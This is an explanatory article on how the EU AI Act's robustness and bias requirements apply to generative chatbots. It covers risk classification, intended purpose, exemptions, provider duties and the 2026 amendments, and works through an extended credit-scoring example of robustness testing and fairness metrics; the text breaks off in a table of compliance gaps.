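# How the EU AI Act's robustness and fairness requirements apply to generative chatbots

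## When a chatbot must meet the AI Act's robustness and fairness rules

The AI Act, officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages between 2025 and 2028. Apart from outright bans, its strictest rules apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. A company that sells such a system must examine the data used to develop it for bias and must make the system robust, which in the Act means resilient to unintended errors, faults and inconsistencies. The Act has no requirement called "fairness", but the word is a convenient label for its duties on bias and discriminatory effects.

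The Act's robustness and fairness duties fit systems with a fixed kind of output fairly well. The European Commission explains them in terms of false positives and false negatives that disproportionately affect marginalised groups. A refused loan can be a false negative, but it is much less clear what would count as one in a chatbot's paragraph of advice. It is therefore unsettled how a chatbot's maker would show that the product is robust and unbiased. This question arises only for some chatbots, because many are not subject to these duties under the Act.

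### A product-safety law for software

The Act follows the method of EU product-safety law, which covers goods such as lifts and medical devices. The seller states what the product is for, checks before sale that it meets the legal requirements for that purpose, keeps a file to prove it, and answers to market surveillance authorities afterwards. For high-risk AI, this check is called a conformity assessment. According to the European Commission, an independent body must carry it out for some systems, and the seller must repeat it after a substantial modification to the system or its purpose.

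A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. In the Commission's example, the developer of a CV-screening tool is a provider and a bank that screens with it is a deployer. The provider has the main robustness and bias duties. The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to a competent person, monitor the system's performance and, where it supplies the input data, ensure that the data are relevant and representative.

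A provider's duties depend on the AI system's risk level. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists four levels. The highest covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems come next. The third level, which includes ordinary chatbots, carries only transparency duties. The fourth covers the many remaining AI systems, on which the Act places almost no duties.

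An AI system can be classified as high-risk by two routes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) gives the fullest account of both. The first route, under Article 6(1) and Annex I, covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where product law already requires a third-party assessment. A chatbot that is medical software could fall under this route. A 2026 amendment excludes AI that only assists users, such as an assistant that explains how to programme a gas boiler, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. The second route, under Article 6(2), covers the uses in Annex III, a closed list spanning eight areas, including education, employment and access to essential services such as credit.

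The Act has separate rules for AI systems, whose duties depend on risk, and for general-purpose AI models, whose duties depend on how capable the model is, as the European Parliament's research service explains in *AI Act* (2025). A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks, such as the language model beneath a chatbot. The AI system is the whole product a person uses, which includes the model and its instructions, filters, retrieved documents and interface. The high-risk duties on robustness and bias apply to the system.

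### One language model, three uses

Suppose a software firm licenses a language model and builds a help bot for an online shop. The bot answers questions about deliveries and returns. Neither subject appears in Annex III, so the bot is not high-risk, and Article 50 is the main provision that applies. The software firm, as provider, must design the bot so that customers learn they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Article 50(2) adds a duty to mark generated text as artificial. Piñeiro (2026), in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*, reports that the Commission issued guidelines on the Act's transparency duties on 20 July 2026. Under Article 4, both the firm and the shop must also take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI.

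That list is nearly complete. If the bot contradicts itself when a customer rephrases a question, or gives less detailed answers to people who write in broken Dutch, the firm has not violated any robustness or bias rule in the Act. It may choose to look for such bias. Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendment, permits providers of any AI system to process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. For systems outside the high-risk tier, the article expressly creates no obligation to do so.

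Other EU law still applies when a chatbot discriminates. Under the national laws that implement the Race Equality Directive (2000/43/EC), the shop may not treat customers worse because of their ethnic origin, and Directives 2000/78/EC and 2006/54/EC prohibit several other kinds of discrimination in employment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and consumer-protection law also apply, since the AI Act is without prejudice to both, as the European Commission points out in the draft guidelines.

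If the same model interviews job applicants, its use is close to one of the European Commission's worked examples, in which a system scores applicants' written or spoken answers in an online assessment, possibly through an avatar that talks with them, and the ranking determines who gets an interview. The Commission places that system in the high-risk tier under point 4(a) of Annex III. A system falls in this tier if its evaluation appreciably influences the hiring decision, even if it does not make the decision itself. It remains high-risk when a human recruiter makes the final decision, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight cannot exempt them. Splitting the product into one module that conducts the conversation and another that ranks the transcripts does not change the tier either, because the Commission treats the two as a single system. It applies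 the same principle to AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose.

The same applies to assessing creditworthiness, as long as the system assesses natural persons. A system intended only to assess companies is not covered. If the shop's help bot starts asking customers about their income to decide who may pay in instalments, it is evaluating creditworthiness and no longer belongs in the transparency tier.

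The providers of the hiring chatbot and the credit chatbot must meet Articles 8 to 15, which include requirements to examine data for bias (Article 10) and make the system robust (Article 15). Whether these articles apply depends largely on the chatbot's task. A chatbot that answers new employees' questions about company policies and training schedules may run on the same model as the hiring chatbot, but the Commission puts it outside point 4(a) because it is used after hiring and doesn't affect anyone's access to work.

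In the third use, the model's developer offers the bare model to other companies, and Chapter V of the Act applies. The developer must document the model, give technical information to the companies that build on it, and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The model itself does not become a high-risk system, no matter how many customers use it to build one. A developer that also sells its own chatbot must also meet the duties that apply to the chatbot. In that case, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises the chatbot in place of national authorities, with exceptions that include some systems from financial institutions.

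### Intended purpose and the all-purpose chatbot

The help bot and the hiring bot differ in their intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", as shown by the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. Two chatbots with identical code can therefore fall into different tiers. The provider has to classify the system before it goes on the market, so the tier does not depend on whether anyone has yet used it in the risky way.

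An all-purpose assistant is hard to fit into this scheme because its provider may name no particular purpose and users can put it to almost any. Many providers forbid certain uses in their terms of service. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines addresses whether such a clause keeps the product out of the high-risk tier. If the provider's materials advertise a tool for almost any task or setting, without restricting it or consistently ruling out high-risk uses, the Commission will consider its intended purpose to include those uses, and the whole system is then high-risk. This applies in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do, as they nearly always are for a capable chatbot.

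A clause in the terms of service does not keep a system out of the high-risk tier if the rest of the provider's presentation contradicts it. On the Commission's reading, a vendor has a high-risk system if its terms forbid use in recruitment but its website shows a personnel manager ranking CVs with the product. By implication, an exclusion is effective if it is clear, concrete and the same in every document. Paragraph 12 concerns only how the provider describes the system, and does not require the provider to block forbidden uses or monitor for them. A vendor that consistently excludes recruitment in its documents could therefore stay outside the tier even if it suspects that many recruiters ignore the ban.

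Paragraph 12 may not fit the statute. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose by what the provider has specified, and a provider that doesn't mention hiring has arguably not specified it. Paragraph 12 also treats foreseeability as a reason to count a use as part of the intended purpose, although two paragraphs earlier the Commission writes that reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside it. The two paragraphs are consistent if a use counts as misuse only once the provider has ruled it out. That reading is sensible and gives vendors a reason to be specific, but it is the Commission's interpretation, and a court could reject it.

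The law firm DLA Piper (2026), advising on tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, argues instead that the user, not the provider of the general-purpose tool, defines the intended purpose, because the user determines the specific use. As a general rule, this is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), under which the provider defines the intended purpose. It fits fairly well when the provider has properly excluded high-risk uses and a customer pursues one anyway. If the provider hasn't excluded any uses, paragraph 12 leads to the opposite result.

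The draft guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission missed the deadline of 2 February 2026 for issuing them, which appears on its *Article 6* page. Its *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a checklist for companies, still referred to the guidelines as a draft in September 2026. The law firm PLMJ nevertheless expects supervisory authorities to take them into account. A vendor of a general assistant would therefore be unwise to wait for the final version before reviewing its sales pages.

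### The exemption, and why profiling removes it

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the tier. Under Article 6(3) it is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The European Commission does not treat this as an invitation to weigh risks freely. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, and if it does, no separate risk test follows. Applied to a recruitment chatbot, they come out roughly like this:

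- **Narrow procedural task.** The bot collects application documents, files them in preset folders and tells applicants which form is missing.
- **Improving finished human work.** A recruiter has written a decision and the bot makes the wording clearer without altering the result.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions.** The bot compares completed decisions with earlier ones and flags discrepancies for a person to review properly.
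- **Preparatory task.** The bot finds the legal provisions and internal guidelines a recruiter will need, and expresses no view on the applicant.

Because this is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights, the Commission reads the conditions narrowly. The bot no longer meets the procedural and preparatory conditions once it labels documents as useful or less useful, attaches a score, or recommends an outcome in a particular case. The provider itself assesses whether the exception applies. It must document that assessment before release, register the system in a public EU database, and give the document to national authorities if they ask.

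A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which the Commission breaks into three parts: the processing is automated, it uses personal data, and it aims to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work, economic situation, health or reliability. Merely sorting people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling. Excluding profiling fits the exemption's purpose, which is to cover systems that leave the judgement of a person to other people, because profiling is itself such a judgement. A chatbot is profiling if it interviews an applicant and assesses the answers, or if it estimates whether somebody will repay a loan, so the exemption will rarely apply to these two uses.

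The exemption can also fail in less obvious cases. The Commission describes a system that checks recruitment decisions for departures from company policy. The system might have qualified under the third condition, but it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. That is profiling of the recruiters, so the system remains high-risk. Profiling alone does not make a system high-risk, however. A shop's bot that recommends shoes based on a customer's past orders profiles that customer, but it does not need the exemption because recommending shoes is not on the Annex III list.

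### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party may take on the provider's duties in three situations, which the European Commission summarises in the draft. The first is when it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. The second is when it substantially modifies such a system and the system remains high-risk. The third is when it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that the system becomes high-risk.

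The last of these matters most for chatbots because they are unusually easy to repurpose. Suppose the shop has its help bot question applicants for warehouse jobs and pick the ten best. It can do this by giving the bot new instructions, without retraining the model. The shop was a deployer with very few duties, but this change makes it the provider of a high-risk system. It must now meet all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and carry out a conformity assessment of a product it did not build.

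The software firm is then no longer the provider of that system. Article 25(2), as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), normally requires the firm to help the new provider with technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, and the firm can be fined if it doesn't. This obligation doesn't apply if the firm had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

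A vendor can therefore keep its chatbot out of the high-risk tier by banning high-risk uses, provided the ban is consistent enough to satisfy paragraph 12. A customer who ignores the ban becomes the provider and has no claim to the vendor's documentation under Article 25(2). If the vendor has left high-risk uses open, the chatbot was high-risk from the start, and an employer who screens applicants with it remains a deployer because the chatbot's purpose hasn't changed. The employer uses the chatbot in the same way in both cases, so the wording of the vendor's sales material determines which of them must prove robustness and examine the data for bias.

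It is also unclear how much a user must do to change a system's intended purpose. A company that configures a general assistant as its standard tool for screening CVs has presumably changed it, but a recruiter who pastes in three CVs on one occasion may only have misused the assistant. DLA Piper writes that such a user "may assume provider obligations", and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

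### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for Annex I systems. The European Parliament and Council postponed both dates in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July 2026. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline.

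| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, AI literacy | 2 February 2025 (the newest prohibition, on AI-generated intimate and child-abuse material: 2 December 2026) |
| General-purpose AI models (Chapter V) | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency, including chatbot disclosure (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 (marking of generated content by systems already on the market: 2 December 2026) |
| High-risk systems under Annex III, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
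| High-risk systems under Annex I, such as medical software | 2 August 2028 |

The rules that concern the shop's help bot and the bare model thus already apply, while the provider of a hiring chatbot has until December 2027. Some providers will have longer, because under Article 111(2) a high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The grace period depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the EU market, and later units of the same design share it. A hiring chatbot released in November 2027 could therefore in principle be sold for years without meeting Articles 8 to 15. Its provider would have to leave the design essentially unchanged, which is hard for a product built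 on a language model that its supplier keeps replacing.

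## How a conventional high-risk system would show robustness and fairness

The robustness and bias duties fit credit scoring. Suppose a bank develops a scoring system for consumer loans and puts it into service under its own name, making the bank both provider and deployer. The system calculates a score from an applicant's income, debts, time in the current job and payment history, and approves the loan if the score reaches a cut-off. Before release, the bank tests the system on 2,000 past loans with known repayment outcomes. Half the borrowers belong to ethnic group A and half to group B. The system makes the right decision in 1,700 cases, an accuracy of 85%.

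The Act has no pass mark to compare the 85% with, so the bank has to work out from the wording of Articles 10 and 15 what it must show.

### The wording of Article 15

Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Under Article 15(4), they must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that come from interaction with people or other systems. Article 15 does not formally define robustness (European Commission, *Article 15*), and the 2026 amendment did not change its text. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but until these exist, the bank has to choose its own.

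Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) compare the article's terms with those of machine-learning research and distinguish robustness from cybersecurity by the cause of the disturbance. Robustness, under paragraph 4, covers unintentional causes, while cybersecurity, under paragraph 5, covers deliberate attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit a system's vulnerabilities. If the bank's system received an income of €3,200 instead of €32,000, it would produce the same wrong score whether a clerk had dropped a zero or an intruder had altered the record. The clerk's mistake would fall under paragraph 4 and the intruder's change under paragraph 5.

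An applicant who overstates her income fits neither paragraph neatly. She acts deliberately, but she is entitled to fill in the form, and the only weakness she exploits may be that the software doesn't check what she types. A careful bank would test for overstated incomes anyway, since they will be more common than intrusions.

The distinction matters when the bank looks for methods, because researchers use "robustness" for both. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to assess the Act's robustness requirement, describes the usual division of the field. Adversarial robustness is stability against inputs crafted to mislead the model, and natural robustness is stability against disturbances that arise by themselves, such as noise or a change in the population. A published result on adversarial robustness is therefore mainly evidence of what the Act calls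 cybersecurity.

Cybersecurity and robustness can also have different routes to compliance. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council added Article 42(3), which covers high-risk systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. If such a system fulfils the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law, it counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. Article 42(3) does not cover robustness, so the bank would still have to prove robustness separately.

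Nolte and colleagues also point out that "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" are different standards. The first lets a provider stop at a level that suits the system's purpose and risks, while the second requires the provider to do everything it can to make the system resilient. Suppose the bank could halve the harm from missing data by switching to a simpler scoring formula, but accuracy on complete applications would fall from 85% to 83%. Paragraph 4 seems to require the switch when read alone. But paragraph 1 also requires appropriate accuracy, and a provider cannot maximise two properties that trade off against each other.

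The more workable reading limits paragraph 4 by paragraph 1 and by Article 8(1), which ties all these requirements to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The bank would then have to adopt the protections normal in its field and give reasons for rejecting others. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* draws on safety regulation, where the duty is often to do whatever is "reasonably practicable", and proposes tests for what counts as appropriate mitigation. This approach would give the bank a familiar way to argue about cost, but the words "as possible" remain in the Act, and a strict authority could hold the bank to them.

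The Act does not define "consistently" either, as Nolte and colleagues note. It could mean that accuracy should not decline over the years, that it should not fluctuate from month to month, or that identical applications should receive identical scores. A fixed scoring formula always gives identical applications the same score, but its accuracy can still decline or fluctuate. Average accuracy would not show the fluctuation, since a system that alternates between 80% and 90% has the same average as one that stays at 85%. The Act defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose" (wording reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The bank can use this definition to decide what to track, but not to determine how much variation is acceptable. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), emphasises decline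 over time in its non-binding guide to robustness and expects providers to take measures against it after release.

### The bank's robustness test

Tamponi and colleagues split the robustness requirement into two questions, "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", because no system is robust in every respect and under all conditions. The provider has to name the aspect of performance that should stay stable and the disturbances under which it should do so. It also needs a baseline, the system's performance under normal conditions, and a tolerance, the largest acceptable departure from that baseline. The tolerance should be smaller where more is at stake.

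The aspect that should stay stable depends on which errors do the most harm. For a children's video filter, Tamponi and colleagues prefer high precision, meaning that nearly everything the filter lets through is harmless, even if it also blocks many acceptable videos. A shop may prefer high recall, meaning that it catches most shoplifters, and accept false alarms. An unpaid loan costs the bank money, while a wrongful refusal mostly harms the applicant. If the bank tracked only unpaid loans, it could call its system robust even as it refused more and more good borrowers. The bank therefore starts with overall accuracy, which counts both errors.

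It then lists the disturbances it expects in practice. Applicants leave the employment field blank, enter monthly income where the form asks for annual income, or have payment records that are two months out of date. Incomes also rise with inflation, and a recession changes who repays. A general aim such as robustness to "dissimilar inputs" would not help here, as Tamponi and colleagues point out, because a model may perform well on varied inputs from its own field and fail completely on unrelated ones.

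The bank copies its 2,000 test applications and introduces the first three disturbances into the copy, each about as often as it occurs in real applications. Before running the system, it sets a maximum acceptable drop in accuracy of four percentage points. The system is right on 1,700 of the clean applications (85%) and 1,640 of the disturbed ones (82%), so the drop is acceptable. Inflation and recession need a different test, for example on applications from a later year, because they change the whole population and not just single entries.

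The three-point fall in accuracy is a net figure, so it understates how many decisions changed. If 100 decisions changed from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right, the net loss is 60, but 140 applicants, or 7%, received a different decision because of a blank field or an old record. Whether that is acceptable depends on what should stay stable. If it is the accuracy of the portfolio, the system passes. If it is each applicant's decision, the bank needs a separate tolerance for changed decisions. Article 15 does not specify which of the two the bank should choose.

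The bank can also improve its result without changing the formula. Article 15(4) permits backup and fail-safe plans, and *Recital 75* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts the system when it encounters anomalies or operates outside its predetermined boundaries. The bank could send every application with a blank employment field to a loan officer. Accuracy on the remaining applications would probably rise, partly because the hardest cases would no longer be counted. The bank should therefore report how many applications it diverts, because a system that diverts half of them can look more robust than it is.

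AESIA sets out much the same procedure in six steps: set the requirements and metrics, plan the experiments, run them, analyse the results, interpret them, and decide whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, the provider goes back to fix the weak stage. AESIA's worked example is a system that helps decide which employees to promote. The provider sets thresholds for four properties, including stability and sensitivity, and builds separate validation data for each. It combines statistical and empirical tests because no suitable formal method (a mathematical proof about the system's behaviour) is available. It then uses AUC and lift to measure how well the system ranks people. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen suitable person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuitable one. Lift compares the share of suitable people among those the system selects with their share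 among all candidates.

AESIA's example leaves out the thresholds, which are what a provider most needs to know. The guide's annex on robustness metrics lists measures such as Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which describe how well a classifier performs on one set of data. They are evidence of robustness only if the provider calculates them on both clean and disturbed data and compares the results.

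AESIA's distinction between local and global robustness is more useful for the bank. A local test examines inputs close to one case, for example whether a 1% change in a particular applicant's income reverses the decision. The result covers only the cases tested. A global property must hold for every valid input, for example that a higher income never lowers the score when everything else stays the same. If the bank uses a simple points table, it can establish this by reading the table. With a large neural network, it would need formal methods, which AESIA describes as demanding in processing power and memory.

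### The bias duties

Article 10 covers training, validation and testing data. Paragraph 2(f) requires the provider to examine these data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited under EU law. Paragraph 2(g) requires appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases found. The European Commission's *Article 10* page also lists duties that matter for bias but do not mention it. The provider must consider where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, what they are supposed to measure, and what is missing.

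Under Article 10(3), the data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and Article 10(4) extends this to the place and setting of use. If the bank lends throughout Portugal but its records come mostly from Lisbon, it needs more data from the rest of the country, which it may add as a second data set. Representative data need not contain equal numbers from each group, so a group that makes up 5% of both applicants and records may still be too small for a reliable test.

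The bank could examine its data conscientiously and still release a system that treats the groups differently. Articles 10 and 15 set no express limit on differences in outcome, although Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* page gives one purpose of good data as ensuring that the system "does not become a source of discrimination". The Act addresses outcomes mainly through the technical file, which, according to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, must include the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts and the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups. To supply these, the bank has to run the system and count its decisions by group.

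The assumptions behind the data deserve as much attention as the counts. The bank treats repayment as proof that a person was creditworthy. If it used to charge borrowers in group B higher interest, more of them may have defaulted as a result, and the records would then overstate the risk of lending to group B on ordinary terms. A system that predicts those records perfectly would reproduce the effect of the old interest rates. The bank should discover this when it examines, under Article 10(2)(d), what the data are "supposed to measure and represent".

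### Sensitive data after the 2026 amendment

To compare ethnic groups, the bank must know who belongs to each one. The GDPR treats ethnic origin as a special category of data and prohibits processing it unless an exception applies. Article 10(5) of the Act originally gave providers of high-risk systems such an exception. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council moved it to Article 4a with the same conditions and safeguards.

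Article 4a allows deployers as well as providers to use sensitive data to look for bias, so a bank that buys its scoring system from another company may now do this, though the article does not require it. The legislators included deployers because deployers can cause bias too. A high-risk provider's duty to examine its data still comes from Article 10(2)(f).

The bank must meet six conditions, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* page sets out in full. Under two of them, other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose, and the bank must record why. Two more require security measures, limits on reuse and strict access control. The remaining two are likely to cause the most trouble in practice. No other party may receive or access the data, so it is doubtful whether the bank may give them to an outside testing firm. The bank must also delete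 the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, so it may have to collect them again to test a later version.

The EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and the EDPS, recommended in January 2026 keeping the requirement that such processing be strictly necessary, as the National Law Review reported, and the final text contains those words. The bank can compare men with women, or younger applicants with older ones, under the ordinary rules of the GDPR, because sex and age are not special categories.

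### Why unequal groups force a choice of measure

The bank counts borrowers who repaid as creditworthy. The share of creditworthy test borrowers, called the base rate, is 60% in group A (600 of 1,000) and 40% in group B (400 of 1,000). In both groups, the system approves 80% of the creditworthy borrowers and 10% of the rest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy and approved | 480 of 600 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
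| Not creditworthy but approved | 40 of 400 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| All approvals | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 380 of 1,000 (38%) |
| Approvals that prove sound | 480 of 520 (92%) | 320 of 380 (84%) |
| Correct decisions | 840 of 1,000 (84%) | 860 of 1,000 (86%) |

Whether this system is fair depends on which measure in the table is used. It satisfies equalised odds, because people who will repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, and the same is true of people who will not. But members of group A get loans more often, so the system violates demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. It also violates predictive parity, which requires the same share of approved loans to be repaid in each group. The accuracy figures, which Annex IV expressly requires, are slightly better for group B. A bank that reported only those figures could make the system appear to favour group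 B.

The approval rates differ because the two groups have different shares of creditworthy people. If *p* is the share of creditworthy people in a group, the system approves 0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) of the group, or 0.1 + 0.7*p*. With *p* at 0.6 this is 52%, and with *p* at 0.4 it is 38%. If the system approves creditworthy people more often than others, and its approval rates for creditworthy people and for others are the same in both groups, the group with the larger share of creditworthy people will have a higher overall approval rate.

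A similar calculation explains why approvals are more often sound in group A. The system approves a creditworthy person eight times as readily as another person (80% against 10%). Group A has three creditworthy applicants for every two who are not, so it has 12 sound approvals for every unsound one. Group B has two creditworthy applicants for every three who are not, so it has only 5.3 sound approvals for every unsound one. Better prediction narrows this gap, and a perfect system would close it, because all approvals would be sound. But it would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B, which is further from demographic parity than the bank's system.

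The bank could move the cut-off for one or both groups. The figures below are invented, but a single scoring system could produce all of them at different cut-offs.

| Aim | Approved (A / B) | Creditworthy applicants refused (A / B) | Approvals that prove sound (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 52% / 38% | 20% / 20% | 92% / 84% |
| Equal approval rates | 45% / 45% | 28% / 15% | 96% / 76% |
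| Equally sound approvals | 52% / 30% | 20% / 31% | 92% / 92% |

If the bank approves both groups at the same rate, a creditworthy applicant from group A is nearly twice as likely to be refused as one from group B. In this example the bank still makes 900 loans, but 128 go unpaid instead of 100. If the bank instead ensures that approved loans are equally likely to be repaid in both groups, the effect on applicants is reversed. The bank becomes stricter with group B and refuses nearly a third of that group's creditworthy applicants.

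The Act does not specify which of these measures to use, but Article 10(2)(f) gives some guidance by referring to discrimination prohibited under EU law. Under the Race Equality Directive, a neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. In a dispute, the approval rates of 52% and 38% would probably be evidence of that disadvantage. The bank would point to the equal error rates and the aim of avoiding bad loans, and the claimant could reply that another scoring formula predicts repayment equally well with a smaller gap in approval rates.

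The same directive makes two of the policies in the table risky. A separate cut-off for each ethnic group treats people with identical finances differently because of their origin, which is direct discrimination unless the bank can justify it under the narrow rules on positive action. It is usually safer to change something that applies to everyone, such as the inputs or the training data, and measure again. Article 4a would permit using ethnic data to detect and correct bias, but it would not make every correction lawful.

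Small differences between groups may also be due to chance. With 400 creditworthy people in group B, a measured approval rate of 80% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, and the difference between the two groups' rates has a margin of about five. The bank's finding of exactly equal error rates is therefore compatible with a real gap of several points. Ruling out such a gap would require a larger test.

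Bias can also arise after release. Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn to prevent, as far as possible, biased outputs from influencing later inputs. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* page gives the example of a hiring assistant that is biased against a demographic group and becomes more biased by learning from its own results. The bank could face a similar problem that is harder to notice. In the test, its system refused 120 creditworthy people in group A and 80 in group B. In real use, such people never get the chance to repay, so if the bank retrains the system only on completed loans, the new data won't show these mistakes. AESIA recommends applying the safeguards to periodic retraining, which would include the bank's, as well as to systems that learn automatically.

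The bank should also repeat the robustness test by group. The disturbances caused 60 additional errors. If 15 of these are in group A and 45 in group B, accuracy drops from 84% to 82.5% in group A and from 86% to 81.5% in group B. This could happen if more people in group B have irregular jobs and leave the employment field blank. The system as a whole stayed within its four-point tolerance, but the 4.5-point drop in group B would exceed it. Recital 75 lists biased outputs among the possible consequences of poor robustness.

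### The existing ISO/IEC documents

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published documents on most of these steps. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) surveys methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It groups them into statistical methods, which calculate performance over a data set; formal methods, which prove a property over a range of inputs; and empirical methods, which rely on trials and expert judgement. A second part, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), covers formal methods in more detail.

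The European standards organisations have adopted TR 24029-1, but Tamponi and colleagues call it highly generic. They say it describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, which no real system can do, and lists metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall without specifying which suits a given use. It also covers only neural networks, so the many banks that score applicants with logistic regression or decision trees would have to apply its methods by analogy.

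Two documents address bias. ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) describes how bias enters an AI system through people's assumptions, data and engineering decisions, and how to measure it, including by the comparisons of approval and error rates used above. It is a technical report, so it offers the bank guidance but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) covers the treatment of unwanted bias in machine learning for classification, which sorts cases into categories, and regression, which predicts a number. The bank's system does both when it calculates a score and then approves or refuses. Typical treatments in this field are giving under-represented records more weight, penalising unequal errors during training, and adjusting the outputs afterwards.

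These documents would help the bank describe its tests in terms an authority recognises, but they do not specify whether a three-point loss of accuracy is acceptable or which fairness measure should take priority. Following them also gives no legal presumption of compliance. That requires a harmonised standard, and the European drafts intended for that role are a separate project. Checklists do not supply criteria for acceptable results either. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* page, for instance, lists yes-or-no items such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports, and a bank could answer yes even if its system had failed the test.

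### What makes the credit score testable

The bank still has to make several contestable choices, but it can state each of them as a number and let others check the result. This is possible because the system can only approve or refuse, so anyone can see whether a blank field changed the decision. Similar checks are possible when the input is free text. AESIA describes a system that classifies reports to the police as true or false, and tests it by taking equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly changing 5% of the words in each, and comparing the classifications. Random substitutions don't closely imitate how people vary their wording, but the results are easy to compare because there are only two possible labels.

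The bank can also count errors in the same way for both groups, with each wrongful refusal counting as one error. It can then divide the errors in each group by the number of applicants and calculate how much chance might have affected the result. These errors are not equally serious, since one person may miss a holiday while another goes without a car needed for work.

Finally, the bank can check its decisions to lend against a right answer, because a borrower eventually repays or doesn't. It lacks that answer for the applicants it turned away. Its 2,000 test cases are all people who received a loan in the past, and it doesn't know whether the others would have repaid. It can obtain some of the missing answers by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and seeing who repays.

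## The case for measures and thresholds declared by the provider

Paul and Nandy (2026) argue in *Governance-as-Code* that a chatbot's provider can state its choices as numbers under the existing articles, much as the bank did. Wherever the Act uses a vague phrase, such as "appropriate level" or "possible biases", the provider would choose a measure and a threshold, record its reasons, and run the test automatically before each release. An authority that disagreed with a number could then see why the provider chose it and contest it.

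This view has more support in the Act than Paul and Nandy mention. Article 9(8) requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, but it does not specify who defines them. Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Providers also have little other guidance at present. According to the European Parliament's research service, the standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems by October 2026, and it covers quality management.

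### Seven gaps and 43 checks

Paul and Nandy examined whether an engineering team could implement each of Articles 8 to 15 as written for a system built on a language model. They argue that the drafters assumed a system that has a limited set of outputs, gives the same output for the same input, has traceable training data and uses decision rules that a person can follow. They found seven places where those assumptions cause problems.

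| Duty | Difficulty with a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Data governance (Article 10) | The same question can produce different answers and retrieve different documents |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Another company trained the language model, and the chatbot's own documents may change daily |
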